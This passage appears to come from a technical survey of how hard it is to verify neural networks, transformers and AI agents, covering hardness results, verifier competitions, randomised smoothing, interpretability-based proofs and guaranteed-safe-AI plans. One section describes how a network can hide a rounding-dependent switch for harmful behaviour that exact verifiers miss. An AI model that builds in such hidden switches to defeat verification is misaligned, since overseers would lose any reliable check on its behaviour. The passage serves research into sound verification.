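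*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) shows that exact verification stays hard when random noise is added to a network's weights. The proof starts from a known result that it is NP-hard to distinguish 3-SAT formulas whose clauses can all be true at once from formulas in which every assignment makes at least a tenth of the clauses false. It translates each formula into a network, and the largest outputs in the two cases differ by at least m/30, where m is the number of clauses. Noise with a standard deviation of about 0.0005 in every weight has a total effect that also grows with m but is usually smaller than this gap. The chance that the noise changes the right answer is at most e^(−m/8), which is below 0.04% for 64 clauses. So unless randomised algorithms can solve NP problems quickly, no exact verifier is fast on average over the noise for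 every starting network.

This still concerns the worst starting network. Soltanalian doesn't claim that typical trained networks are hard to verify. We can find out whether they are by trying to verify them.

### The refuted hypothesis

Some estimates of the minimum difficulty of verification relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. The hypothesis was that, for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case on formulas with n variables. AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it in October 2026. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm without human input. Both refutations come with proofs in Lean.

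Lance Fortnow's blog post *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm as 2 to a power proportional to n log log n / √(log n), up to a polynomial factor. This exponent eventually falls below cn for any positive c, but it is far too large for the running time to be polynomial. 3-SAT is still NP-complete and P ≠ NP is still an open question, so the NP-hardness results about networks still hold.

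The refutation does invalidate a proof by Froese and colleagues. In a version of their paper dated September 2026, they used the hypothesis to prove that working through a network's regions one by one is essentially the best possible method. That claim may still be true, since, as Fortnow points out, refuting the hypothesis does not refute its consequences.

Without using the hypothesis, Froese and colleagues also translate the problem of finding k points in a graph that are all connected to one another into a question about a network with one hidden layer and a number of inputs proportional to k. If verification could be done in time whose exponent doesn't grow with the number of inputs, the graph problem could be solved in time whose exponent doesn't grow with k. The translation remains valid, but the hypothesis had been an important reason to think that the exponent for the graph problem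 must grow.

The new algorithm also does not speed up verification in practice. Fortnow notes that it gives nothing new for problems such as the travelling salesman, because translating them into 3-SAT requires too many variables. The same is probably true of neural networks, since a formula needs many variables to represent arithmetic with weights. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store.

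### Smooth units and an open question

Many networks use smooth functions instead of ReLU, such as the sigmoid, e^z / (e^z + 1), which rises gradually from 0 to 1. In these networks, fixing which units are active doesn't make the output linear, so the method of cases fails.

No one knows whether any other method always works. In *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*, Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023) studied networks that may combine ReLU, the sigmoid, the similar function tanh, and ln(ReLU(z) + 1). They proved that verification of these networks is decidable if and only if there is a decision procedure for statements about real numbers that use addition, multiplication, order and the exponential function. The logician Alfred Tarski found a procedure for such statements without the exponential function. Whether there is also a procedure for statements that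 include it has been an open question since the 1950s, and the lecture notes still listed the question as open in April 2026.

Exponentials cause trouble when a verifier has to decide whether two numbers are exactly equal. Suppose a network must keep its output below 0.5, and its output on some input agrees with 0.5 to a thousand decimal places. Computing more digits will eventually reveal a difference if there is one, but only a proof can show that the two numbers are equal.

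*Verisig* (2018), which concerns neural networks that control physical systems, shows that verification is decidable for sigmoid networks if Schanuel's conjecture, an unproved statement about exponentials, is true. It also shows that for sigmoid networks with one hidden layer, verification is decidable without the conjecture, under mild assumptions about the weights.

Allowing a small tolerance δ avoids the problem. In Bournez and colleagues' version, the verifier must raise an alarm if some output comes within δ of the forbidden region, and must approve the network if every output stays more than 2δ away. In between, either answer is acceptable. They proved that this version is NP-complete for common smooth functions, even with only six units per layer. An engineer loses little by accepting a tolerance, because a network that comes so close to a forbidden output probably needs changing anyway.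 So the open question about exponentials is not a serious obstacle to verifying real networks.

### Networks that run repeatedly

A recurrent network feeds its output back in as its next input and can continue for any number of rounds. A neural controller is similar because each action changes the situation it must respond to next. If nothing limits the number of rounds, a run has no fixed length, and verification is again undecidable.

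Bournez and colleagues prove this by building, for any Turing machine, a ReLU network with four units per layer that simulates the machine when applied repeatedly. The network stores each half of the machine's tape as a single number in base 4, with the digit 1 for a 0 on the tape and the digit 3 for a 1. For example, the tape 1, 0, 1 becomes 0.313 in base 4, which is 55/64. Binary would not work because 0.0111… and 0.1 are the same binary number but would stand for different tapes.

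Numbers that begin with the digit 1 are below 1/2, and those that begin with 3 are at least 3/4. The output of a ReLU unit cannot jump, but the gap between these ranges lets such units read the first digit reliably. Multiplying by 4 and subtracting that digit removes it. For example, 4 × 55/64 − 3 = 7/16, or 0.13 in base 4, which represents the rest of the tape. The network can add a digit by reversing these operations.

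Verification questions usually concern a whole box of starting values, and almost none of the points in a box represent a tape. The network might reach the forbidden region from a point that doesn't represent a tape, even if the machine never halts. One of the network's four numbers therefore becomes positive, and stays positive, as soon as the simulation reads an invalid digit.

The difficulty of finding out whether the network can reach a given region depends on the limit on the number of rounds:

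| Limit on rounds | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Written as a row of marks, one per round | NP-complete |
| Written in binary | NEXP-complete |
| None | undecidable |

A limit of a million rounds takes only 20 binary digits to write, so a short question can concern a very long run. NEXP-complete problems are the hardest problems whose "yes" answers have certificates that a computer can check in exponential time. Mathematicians have proved that no polynomial-time method solves them, but have only conjectured this for NP-complete problems.

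The last row applies even to a single network. If the machine is universal, the network's starting points can encode every program, so no algorithm can determine for every starting point whether the network will ever reach the halting region.

This requires numbers with unlimited digits. Each tape symbol takes two bits, so a 32-bit number holds about sixteen symbols. Four such numbers have 2^128 possible combinations of values, and a network with no other memory must stop changing or start repeating within that many rounds. The undecidable question therefore becomes decidable in principle on real hardware, but 2^128 is about 3 × 10^38, too many combinations to check one by one.

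### Networks that read graphs

A graph network takes a graph as input, such as a molecule with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges. Each node starts with some numbers, which the network updates in every round using the sum of the messages from the node's neighbours. After a fixed number of rounds, the network either classifies each node or adds up the results from all nodes to classify the whole graph.

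Even with a fixed number of rounds, questions about a graph network's verdicts on whole graphs can be undecidable if the graphs may have any size, because a graph can contain the full record of a run. Each node of a directed graph can hold a step number and one state of the recurrent network that simulates a Turing machine. A graph network can check that each node has at most one predecessor, and that a node with a predecessor holds exactly the state the recurrent network would produce next and a step number one higher. A node without a predecessor must hold the starting state and step 0. The step numbers prevent the nodes from forming a cycle, which would have no starting node.

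If the network adds up the errors at all nodes, the total is 0 only for a genuine record. So a graph with no errors and a halting state exists if and only if the machine halts. No algorithm can decide, for every graph network of this kind, whether such a graph exists.

Verdicts on single nodes are easier to verify if each node has a limited number of neighbours. With at most four neighbours per node and three rounds, a node's verdict depends on at most 53 nodes, including itself. These nodes can be connected in only finitely many ways, and if the network uses ReLU units, the method of cases can decide the question for each way.

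### Transformers

Language models are transformers, which read a sequence of tokens (words or parts of words) and predict the next one. An operation called attention lets each position draw on information from other positions. The number of layers is fixed, so a single prediction always finishes. The length of the text, the number of tokens the model writes before it stops, and the precision of its numbers can all vary.

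All three have limits in deployed models, which is why Agarwal exempted these models from the undecidability result. Exhaustive search can then in principle settle a question about all prompts up to a certain length, though there are far too many to try. If the model always chooses the most probable token, a prompt that produces a forbidden reply is a short certificate that the model can produce one. If no such prompt exists, showing this requires a proof that covers many prompts at once.

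If prompts can be any length, some questions about a model are undecidable even when it writes only one token. The prompt can be a record of a Turing machine's run, with the tape written out after each step and every copy the same length. A transformer with exact arithmetic can use attention to compare each cell with the same cell and its neighbours in the previous copy, so it can check the whole record in a fixed number of layers. The machine halts if and only if some prompt makes the transformer output "valid".

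A model that writes out its reasoning can also draw on what it has already written. Bournez and colleagues mention that Merrill and Sabharwal showed in 2024 that transformers become more powerful as the number of reasoning steps grows. Agarwal cites several proofs that transformers can simulate any Turing machine under particular assumptions. If such a model can write unlimited text, no general algorithm can determine whether it will ever finish its answer to a given prompt.

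Limiting the precision of the numbers does not prevent this, because a low-precision model can use its text as a queue, reading the oldest token and adding a new one at the end, and a machine with a long enough queue can carry out any computation. Limiting how much text the model can read does prevent it. If the model reads only the last 1,000 tokens and always outputs the most probable next token, those tokens are its whole memory, so the question is decidable in principle, as it is for any computer with finite memory. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^5,000 possible sequences of that length, and answering the question by running the model could take about that many steps.

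### Agents that write and run code

An agent combines a model with software that stores the model's notes, runs the code the model writes and returns the results. A claim about what the agent will do therefore concerns the whole system. The model makes each prediction in a fixed number of steps, but the code it writes may run for any number of steps.

For example, suppose a user asks an agent to simulate Antihydra and send an e-mail if it halts. Antihydra is a six-state Turing machine, and nobody knows whether it halts. The model only has to write a loop of a few lines, and a complete analysis of its weights might even prove that it writes the right loop. That analysis would not show whether the agent will ever send the e-mail, because that depends on whether Antihydra halts. With unlimited memory, an agent that carries out any request like this is an arbitrary program, and no algorithm can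 predict for every request whether it will send the e-mail.

A real agent has finite memory, so questions about it are decidable in principle, even if it receives messages and web pages that nobody can foresee. Its possible behavior can be represented as a graph with a point for each possible state of its memory and, for each possible input, an arrow from that state to the next. Random choices can count as inputs too. The agent can send a forbidden message if and only if some path leads from its starting state to a state in which it sends one. The graph is finite, so a search through it must end, even if the agent runs forever.

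With one terabyte of storage, the number of possible states has about 2.4 trillion digits, so no computer could visit every state. If the agent can rent another server or save files on someone else's, that storage is part of its memory too, and the graph grows further. A cleverer search would sometimes avoid many of the states, but as noted earlier, no general method can predict what arbitrary code will do appreciably faster than running it.

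An agent with a code interpreter is close enough to an arbitrary program for practical purposes, but a single pass through a network is not one. As with the container described earlier, we can still prove that the fixed software around the model limits what the agent's code does, such as who it can email, without knowing whether Antihydra halts. Such a proof doesn't show that the emails are accurate, because that depends partly on the network.

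## What has been proved about trained networks

Verifiers have proved facts about trained networks with more than a hundred million weights, but the facts are narrow. Most are limits on a network's output that hold for every input in a small region. Verifiers start with a relaxation, a simpler over-estimate of what the network can output, because a network that large has too many patterns of active and inactive units to check them all. If everything in the over-estimate meets the specification, the network does too. Verifiers split the problem into cases only where the over-estimate is too loose to show that the specification holds.

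### Bounds first, cases when needed

Interval bound propagation, the method in Agarwal's experiment, calculates a range for each unit in a network. In the earlier network, y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) with x between −1 and 1, each of the two units outputs something between 0 and 1, so the method gives a range of 0 to 2 for y. This range is correct but too wide to prove that y ≤ 1. It is too wide because the method allows for both units outputting 1 at once, which would require x to be both 1 and −1.

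A linear relaxation avoids this by keeping track of x. Between −1 and 1, the graph of ReLU(x) never rises above the straight line that joins its two ends, so ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2. The mirror image of this line gives ReLU(−x) ≤ (1 − x)/2. Adding the two gives

y ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (1 − x)/2 = 1.

The x cancels, which proves the claim without splitting into cases. For a unit whose input z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, the line is u(z − l)/(u − l).

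When a network subtracts a unit's output, the verifier needs a line below the graph instead. Any line az will do if the slope a is between 0 and 1, and the best slope depends on the rest of the network. Consider

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1),

with x between −2 and 2. The output never exceeds 1. The relaxation gives y ≤ (x + 2)/2 − a(x − 1), and the right-hand side is largest at one end of the range, where it equals 2 − a or 3a. A slope of 0 therefore gives a bound of 2, and a slope of 1 gives a bound of 3. The best slope is 1/2, which gives 1.5, so no slope proves that y ≤ 1.

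Branching closes the gap by splitting the range at x = 0, where the first unit switches on. If x ≤ 0, both units are inactive and y = 0. If x ≥ 0, the first unit outputs exactly x and the second outputs at least x − 1 (the lower bound with slope 1), so y ≤ x − (x − 1) = 1. If a gap had remained, the verifier could have kept splitting, at worst until it had fixed every unit as active or inactive. Branching therefore always reaches the right answer for ReLU networks, though it may need exponentially many cases.

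The verifier alpha-beta-CROWN works this way. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), it calculates linear bounds for whole networks on a graphics processor, tightens them by gradient ascent, and includes the branching decisions in the same calculation. It also handles smooth functions such as the sigmoid by bounding their graphs with lines above and below. The best tools have converged on this combination of linear bounds and branching.

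Tighter relaxations need fewer cases, but each case takes longer. One known formulation gives exact bounds, but solving it is NP-hard. *(DNN)²* (Rosen, 2026) loosens that formulation just enough to make it tractable. The resulting bounds were often exact and consistently tighter than those of the standard semidefinite method, which itself requires heavy computation.

### What the tools can settle

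Developers of these tools compete every year. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe the latest round, held in Lisbon, in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The organisers run all the tools on standard rented hardware, with settings that each tool's developers choose. Each problem consists of a network, a specification and a time limit. A tool must either prove that the network meets the specification or supply a counterexample, an input that violates it. In 2025, tools earned 10 points for a correct answer and lost 150 for a wrong one.

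Seven tools took part that year. In the main track, alpha-beta-CROWN settled 2,575 of 2,699 problems, or 95%. It proved the specification in 1,493 cases and found a counterexample in 1,082. Its results varied a great deal between sets of problems, some of which belonged to a second track:

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
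| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 125 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 129 of 200 |
| Tiny ImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 175 of 200 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 |

Verification tools have become much faster on the collision-avoidance networks, which advise aircraft on when to turn and have 300 units each. Early attempts to verify these networks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2025, three tools settled all 186 problems with a limit of 116 seconds for each problem. The three did not all do equally well on other problems, but alpha-beta-CROWN and two others also settled all 100 problems in a set whose networks encode 3-SAT puzzles with up to 100 variables, as the networks in the hardness proofs do.

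The number of parameters is a poor predictor of how hard a network is to verify. VGG-16 has about two thousand times as many parameters as the vision transformers, yet alpha-beta-CROWN settled every problem about it. In some of those problems only one pixel can change, which leaves most of the network's behaviour nearly fixed. In the transformers' problems every pixel can change by up to one brightness level (1/255 of its range), and attention is harder to bound than ReLU units.

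How hard a network is to verify also depends on how it computes its function. A program called Relusplitter rewrites networks so that they compute exactly the same function but are harder to verify. Developers can make a network easier to verify by training it to have tight bounds, which extends the idea of building programs to be checked to neural networks. One of the two vision transformers was trained this way. Both classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly, far below what larger networks achieve on the same images.

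The overall figure of 95% is not an estimate for networks in general. Two tiny sentence classifiers account for 1,080 of the problems. The competitors vote on which problem sets belong to the main track, and the team behind alpha-beta-CROWN proposed several of them. But that team also removed the easiest images from the CIFAR-100 and transformer sets. The time limits were short, at 20 seconds for each sentence problem and 100 seconds for each of these image problems, whereas a company certifying one important network could run a tool for weeks.

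Even so, frontier language models are far beyond what current tools can verify. The leading laboratories generally do not publish the sizes of their models, but Kimi K2, Moonshot's open-weight model from 2025, has about a trillion parameters, more than 7,000 times as many as VGG-16. The small vision transformers are more similar in design to language models, but they have only two or three layers and three attention heads, and their designers replaced one standard component to make verification easier. The best tool still left more than a third of the problems involving them unsettled.

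### Controllers and sentences

Most of these proofs cover one example, such as an image, and slight variations of it. Proofs about controllers can cover much more. Questions about what a controller will ever do are undecidable in general, but an invariant can reduce such a question to one about a single step.

In one set of problems from 2025, the invariant is a neural network that marks each state of a system, such as a combination of position and speed, as safe or unsafe. The verifier must show that every state marked safe meets the safety requirement, and that one step of the controller from any such state leads to a state also marked safe. A system that starts in a state marked safe then stays safe forever. Developers combine the controller, the invariant and a description of the system into one network that runs in a single pass and that ordinary tools can check.

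For a program such as seL4, experts had to write the invariants by hand. Here training produces a candidate, and the verifier checks whether it is correct. Alpha-beta-CROWN proved six of the twelve candidates correct and found counterexamples to the other six. The proofs hold for every state within fixed limits, not just for states near a test example. But the systems had at most six state variables, and the networks had about 4,000 parameters. Such a proof also relies on the description of the system. In a related set of problems about a small drone, a network trained to imitate the drone's physics replaced the physical equations, so the trusted base includes that network.

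The sentence classifiers come closest to language models. One recognises when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot, and the other concerns medical questions. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers. The designers produced variations of a sentence with the same meaning and took the smallest box that contains their lists. The classifier must give the right label for every point in the box. Alpha-beta-CROWN proved this for 433 boxes and found counterexamples in the other 647.

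A proof for one of these boxes doesn't cover wordings of the question that fall outside the box. A counterexample may be a point that no sentence produces. The proofs cover only the computation after the language model has run, so they establish nothing about the language model itself.

### Wrong verdicts and rounded numbers

Verifiers can also give wrong answers. The designers of one set of 50 problems hid a counterexample to every specification, yet NeuralSAT, which came second overall, certified 12 of the specifications, and another tool, CORA, certified 18. On the CIFAR-100 problems, the tool NNV certified 190 of 200, but alpha-beta-CROWN supplied counterexamples to 29, so at least 19 problems must have received both verdicts. NNV includes a statistical method with only probabilistic guarantees, which may explain its mistakes.

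The organisers scored the competition twice. None of these certificates counted as wrong when the organisers required each counterexample to violate the specification exactly on their own computers. When they allowed an error of one millionth, all 30 hidden-counterexample certificates and 19 of NNV's counted as wrong, and NNV fell from first place to last on the CIFAR-100 problems. Alpha-beta-CROWN had no wrong verdicts under either rule. SobolBox, which relies on sampling and does not aim to be sound, had 437 wrong verdicts under the more tolerant rule.

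Kaulen and colleagues introduced the tolerance because the same input can give different outputs on different hardware. Computers usually round the numbers in a neural network to a fixed number of digits, so the result can depend on the order of operations, and different processors may add the numbers in different orders. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, for example, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 is 0, because the first sum rounds back to 100,000,000, but (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 is 1.

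Someone can exploit this. A network could use the expression 1 − ((100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000) to switch on harmful behaviour. The expression is 0 in exact arithmetic but 1 if a computer rounds as above, so a proof about exact arithmetic would show that the switch is always off. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that detect the order and precision of the arithmetic they run on. Every verifier they tested gave wrong results for these networks. A verifier that allows for its own rounding errors may still bound only the exact output, not the output of the deployed network. Szász and colleagues argue that bounding the deployed output takes much more computation.

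This mismatch is like the one between CompCert's description of a processor and the real processor. It matters most when the network comes from a stranger. Engineers who trained a network themselves can leave a margin, for example by proving that an output stays below 0.99 when the requirement is 1, but they also need to prove that rounding changes the output by less than 0.01. That proof would fail for a network with a hidden switch, because rounding changes its output a great deal.

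Rounding also affects certificates for networks whose weights are secret. A company can use a cryptographic method called a zero-knowledge proof to show that its network passed a certification procedure without revealing the weights. Baluta (2026), in *Azkaban*, points out that earlier systems used a procedure designed for exact numbers but ran it in arithmetic even coarser than usual, so they could certify networks that lacked the property being certified. Azkaban computes ranges that remain valid despite the rounding, and it still produces fairness certificates up to a hundred times faster than the best earlier system.

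Independent checking would reduce the other errors. When a verifier has split a problem into cases and found suitable lines for each, the list of cases and lines is a certificate that a much simpler program could check. Kaulen and colleagues describe such checking as a longer-term goal of the competition, whose rules so far require evidence only for counterexamples.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing is a statistical alternative for networks too large for any of these tools, and it works without examining the network's internals. To classify an image, it makes many copies, adds random noise to every pixel of each copy, runs the network on all of them and returns the most common answer. The whole procedure is a new classifier whose answers are provably stable.

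If the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and the network answers "cat" on noisy copies of an image with probability p greater than one half, then the smoothed classifier answers "cat" for every image within a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p) of the original. Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved in 2019 that this is the largest distance anyone can guarantee from p alone. If σ is 0.5 and p is 0.99, the distance is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16.

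The guarantee holds because moving the image by a distance d moves the cloud of noisy copies by d, and the old and new clouds overlap. In the worst case, the network answers "cat" on exactly one side of a flat boundary, and the image moves straight towards the other side. The probability of "cat" then falls from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), which stays above one half if d is less than σΦ⁻¹(p).

Nobody knows p exactly, so it has to be estimated from samples. If the network answers "cat" on all of 1,000 noisy copies, p is at least 0.993 with 99.9% confidence, because a smaller p would produce that result with probability less than 0.001. With σ = 0.5, this certifies a distance of 1.23.

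The method works on networks of any size, but it has several limitations. A certificate has a small chance of being false. It applies to the smoothed classifier, not the original network, and each answer takes many runs of the network. More noise extends the guaranteed distance but lowers accuracy by making images harder to recognise. The certificate guarantees only that the answer stays the same for nearby inputs, even if that answer is wrong. As with the filter that Melo and colleagues put around a model, the guarantee comes from the wrapper, so the network inside can be arbitrary.

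### Proofs that use an explanation

Someone who understands how a network works may find a much shorter proof than a general tool would. The earlier network with 50 inputs had a one-line proof because its units formed pairs. Research into how networks compute their outputs is called mechanistic interpretability. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross et al., 2024) tries to use such understanding to shorten proofs about small transformers trained to output the largest of K numbers. It aims to prove a lower bound on each model's accuracy, the share of inputs it gets right.

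For example, suppose K is 4 and the numbers run from 0 to 63. Running the model on all 64^4 = 16,777,216 sequences proves its exact accuracy. Now suppose researchers find that the model pays most attention to the largest number and copies it to the output. They could then write a shorter proof by measuring how strongly the model prefers the larger number in each of the 4,096 pairs. But they would have to assume the worst about whatever the proof leaves out, for instance that the three smaller numbers all distract the model as much as possible at once, so the proof would guarantee a lower accuracy than the model really has.

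Gross and colleagues found that understanding a model better made shorter proofs possible, and that more faithful explanations gave tighter bounds. But they could do little to shorten the part of the proof about how the model copies information. Their transformers had only one layer and lacked the feed-forward parts that make up much of a language model.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends using compact proofs to grade any explanation of a network. A verifier receives the weights and the explanation, which serves as a certificate, and calculates a guaranteed bound on performance. A wrong explanation will produce a weak or useless guarantee, but it cannot produce a false one, because the verifier checks everything against the weights. The paper cites later work on the method by Wu and colleagues and by Jaburi and colleagues.

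The main obstacle is what Gross and colleagues call compounding structureless errors. No explanation accounts for every detail of the weights, and a proof must assume that the unexplained details all push the output in the same direction. If 10,000 such details can each change the output by up to 0.01, the proof must allow for a total change of 100, which would make any bound useless. If they pushed in random directions, the total change would typically be only about 1. Gross and colleagues therefore suggest that researchers might settle for guarantees about the typical case.

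### Heuristic arguments

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is trying to make such reasoning precise. It calls an argument heuristic if the argument supports an estimate without proving it. The hypothetical estimator mentioned earlier, which would weigh such arguments, is ARC's idea.

The network y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) is again an example. Suppose x follows a standard normal distribution. Each unit then has an average output of 0.40, so we can work out that the average of y is 0.80 without running the network. The variance, which measures how much y varies, is harder to work out. Each unit has a variance of 0.34. If we presume the units are independent, we can add these to get 0.68. The true variance is 0.36, because the units are never active at the same time. This observation is a heuristic argument that corrects the estimate.

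This approach can work only if there is an identifiable reason whenever a simple estimate is badly wrong. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has suggested that outrageous coincidences in mathematics always have a reason. For instance, if 11% of the digits of π were 3s, he would expect an explanation. ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns this idea into a conjecture about reversible circuits, which transform strings of bits and never give two different strings the same output.

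Take a reversible circuit on strings of 3n bits, and call it special if no input that ends in n zeros gives an output that ends in n zeros. For n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If the circuit scrambled them at random, about a thousand of the outputs would end in ten zeros too, and the chance of there being none would be below 1 in 10^444. Some circuits are special for an obvious reason. A circuit that flips every bit, for example, turns the final zeros into ones. ARC conjectures that there is a polynomial-time verifier, which receives a circuit and a piece of advice, such that:

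- for every special circuit, some advice of polynomial length makes the verifier accept;
- for 99% of random reversible circuits, no advice does.

ARC chose this unusual property because simpler ones made the conjecture trivial. If the question were whether a circuit always outputs 1, a verifier could try a few random inputs and ignore the advice.

With 100% in place of 99%, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most researchers doubt. The remaining 1% allows the verifier to accept some circuits that are not special, and ARC gives an example where it would have to. Suppose a circuit leaves the first n bits unchanged and scrambles the other 2n without any pattern. By the same kind of estimate, it has about a 37% chance of being special. If it is special, the only advice available seems to be that the first n bits do not change. That is also true of the 63% of such circuits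 that are not special, so the verifier would accept those too. Even if the conjecture is true, acceptance would not prove that a circuit is special, and for circuits like these it would not even make that likely.

ARC also thinks that the conjecture, if true, probably cannot be proved from the usual axioms of set theory, because nobody could rule out that some circuit is special purely by chance. ARC is interested in the conjecture because of neural networks. A trained network makes far fewer errors than one with random weights, and ARC believes this too must have an explanation, though perhaps not one people could understand. If the conjecture turned out to be false, ARC might change its research direction.

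The practical aim is to estimate how often a model would fail catastrophically, even if nobody has ever seen it fail. If a model fails on one prompt in a billion, a test with a million random prompts has a 99.9% chance of finding no failures. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* reports an algorithm that estimates the average output of an ordinary feedforward network from its weights, more efficiently than sampling does. This result holds on average over networks with random weights. For a trained network, the algorithm would need information about the network's structure, and the paper says ARC does not yet fully understand any non-trivial example of this. Under widely held cryptographic assumptions, some hidden behaviours in a finished network cannot be found efficiently, so ARC plans to record the structure as it forms during training.

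### The limits of interpretability

A compact proof needs an explanation of most of what a network does, but the researchers best placed to explain large models have turned to other work. Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly at fully understanding the mechanisms of its models. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) announced in December that the team has found a complete account of a model's mechanisms difficult to achieve, and now concentrates on research likely to help with safety within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team described a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

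Besides difficulty, Lindsey attributes the change to newer models doing more of their reasoning without writing it down, and to researchers' growing need to find out why a model has misbehaved. The change is not evidence against ARC's conjecture, because under that conjecture explanations could exist even if nobody could find or understand them. But it does mean nobody should expect compact proofs for frontier models soon.

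The Anthropic team has had more success with tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, and the company already uses them for monitoring. These tools can reveal a problem while a model is running, but they do not bound what the model will do on untested inputs. The team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary defence.

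## Whether what matters about an AI system can be specified

Nobody can yet prove much about how a large network will behave, so some researchers propose checking what it produces instead. The network might write a program, a design or a plan, and a small trusted checker would release it only if it came with a valid proof that it meets a specification. AI systems now find many such proofs. Much then depends on whether the specification is right, because a proof that the output meets the wrong specification gives no protection.

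### Guaranteed safe AI

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) bases its plan for controlling advanced AI on two facts. No AI, however intelligent, can prove a false statement in a sound formal system, and checking a proof takes little computation. One proof checker the paper cites has only 300 lines of Python. Under this plan, an AI may write a program and its proof, but people control the checker and, with help from AI, the specification.

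They want hardware to enforce this too. A chip would run only programs with valid proofs, and a drone or a DNA synthesiser would check each action against a set of rules before carrying it out. Terrorists who wanted to use AI to design and release a virus would need design software, computing power, a synthesis machine and drones. Each of these would work only with a proof of safety, so one sound check anywhere in the chain could stop the attack.

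Tegmark and Omohundro expect AI systems to extract the algorithms that neural networks learn and rewrite them as verified code, which would be deployed instead of the networks. They argue that networks are good at learning, but that once a network has found a good algorithm, ordinary code can run it just as efficiently. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used testing library, replies in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that explicit software will not match machine learning at what machine learning does best. For language models, the slow progress in explaining networks supports his view. But an AI can write a verified firewall without anyone extracting an algorithm from its weights, so his objection does not affect a good part of the plan.

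Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that if a safety property of a computer system has no proof, there is a way to violate it, and a powerful AI may find it. They rely on the fact that computers have finitely many states and on Gödel's completeness theorem (not his incompleteness theorems), which states that whatever is true in every structure satisfying some axioms has a proof from those axioms. They are right in principle about a finite machine with a complete description, because if the property holds, a list of all the states the machine can reach would prove it, though the list would usually be far too long to write down. The argument is a good reason to design systems that have short safety proofs, but failing to find a proof does not show that a system is unsafe.

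Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a broader family of approaches with three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world;
- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable;
- a verifier, which proves that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, or bounds the probability that it does not.

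A world model is needed because most safety requirements concern outcomes. A verifier can check a sorting routine using only its input and output, but whether an AI system's output hurts anybody depends on what happens afterward.

A guarantee in this sense does not have to be certain. Dalrymple and colleagues compare it to safety standards for bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. They think tests alone cannot give comparable confidence in an advanced AI, partly because it may behave differently in use.

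### Code that comes with a proof

Software is the easiest place to start, since many programs need little or no world model. The need for verification is also growing. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (De Moura, 2026) describes a 100,000-line C compiler that AI agents at Anthropic wrote in two weeks for under $20,000. It can compile Linux, but unlike CompCert, it has no proof of correctness.

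Leo de Moura is the chief architect of Lean. In a talk, *Lean* (2026), he described a program that does have one. A general-purpose AI converted zlib, a compression library written in C, into Lean. The new version, lean-zip, passed the test suite, and the AI proved this theorem about it, given here in simplified notation:

```
for all data smaller than 1024 * 1024 * 1024 bytes
and every compression level:
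    decompress(compress(data, level)) = data
```

If the proof checker, compiler, runtime and hardware all work correctly, compressing a file of up to about a gigabyte and then decompressing it will return the same file. The theorem does not require the compressed file to be smaller, so two functions that return their input unchanged would also satisfy it. It also covers only data that `compress` has produced, but a program that opens files from the internet must also handle data that `compress` did not produce.

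To try to break lean-zip, the writer of the blog kirancodes.me gave a Claude agent several bug-finding tools and left it to work over a weekend. In more than 105 million runs, the agent found no memory errors in the verified code. It did find one in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program depends on, and it found a way for an attacker to stop lean-zip from working. The blog's conclusion, quoted by jmason.ie (2026), attributes the second flaw to a missing specification. In a later version of the theorem, presented by Lean (2026) in June, the caller sets a maximum output size.

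Proof checkers can have faults too. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug in Lean that made a very short bogus proof of the theorem appear checked. Programmers have written several independent checkers for Lean, and a proof that passes all of them is much less likely to depend on a bug in one.

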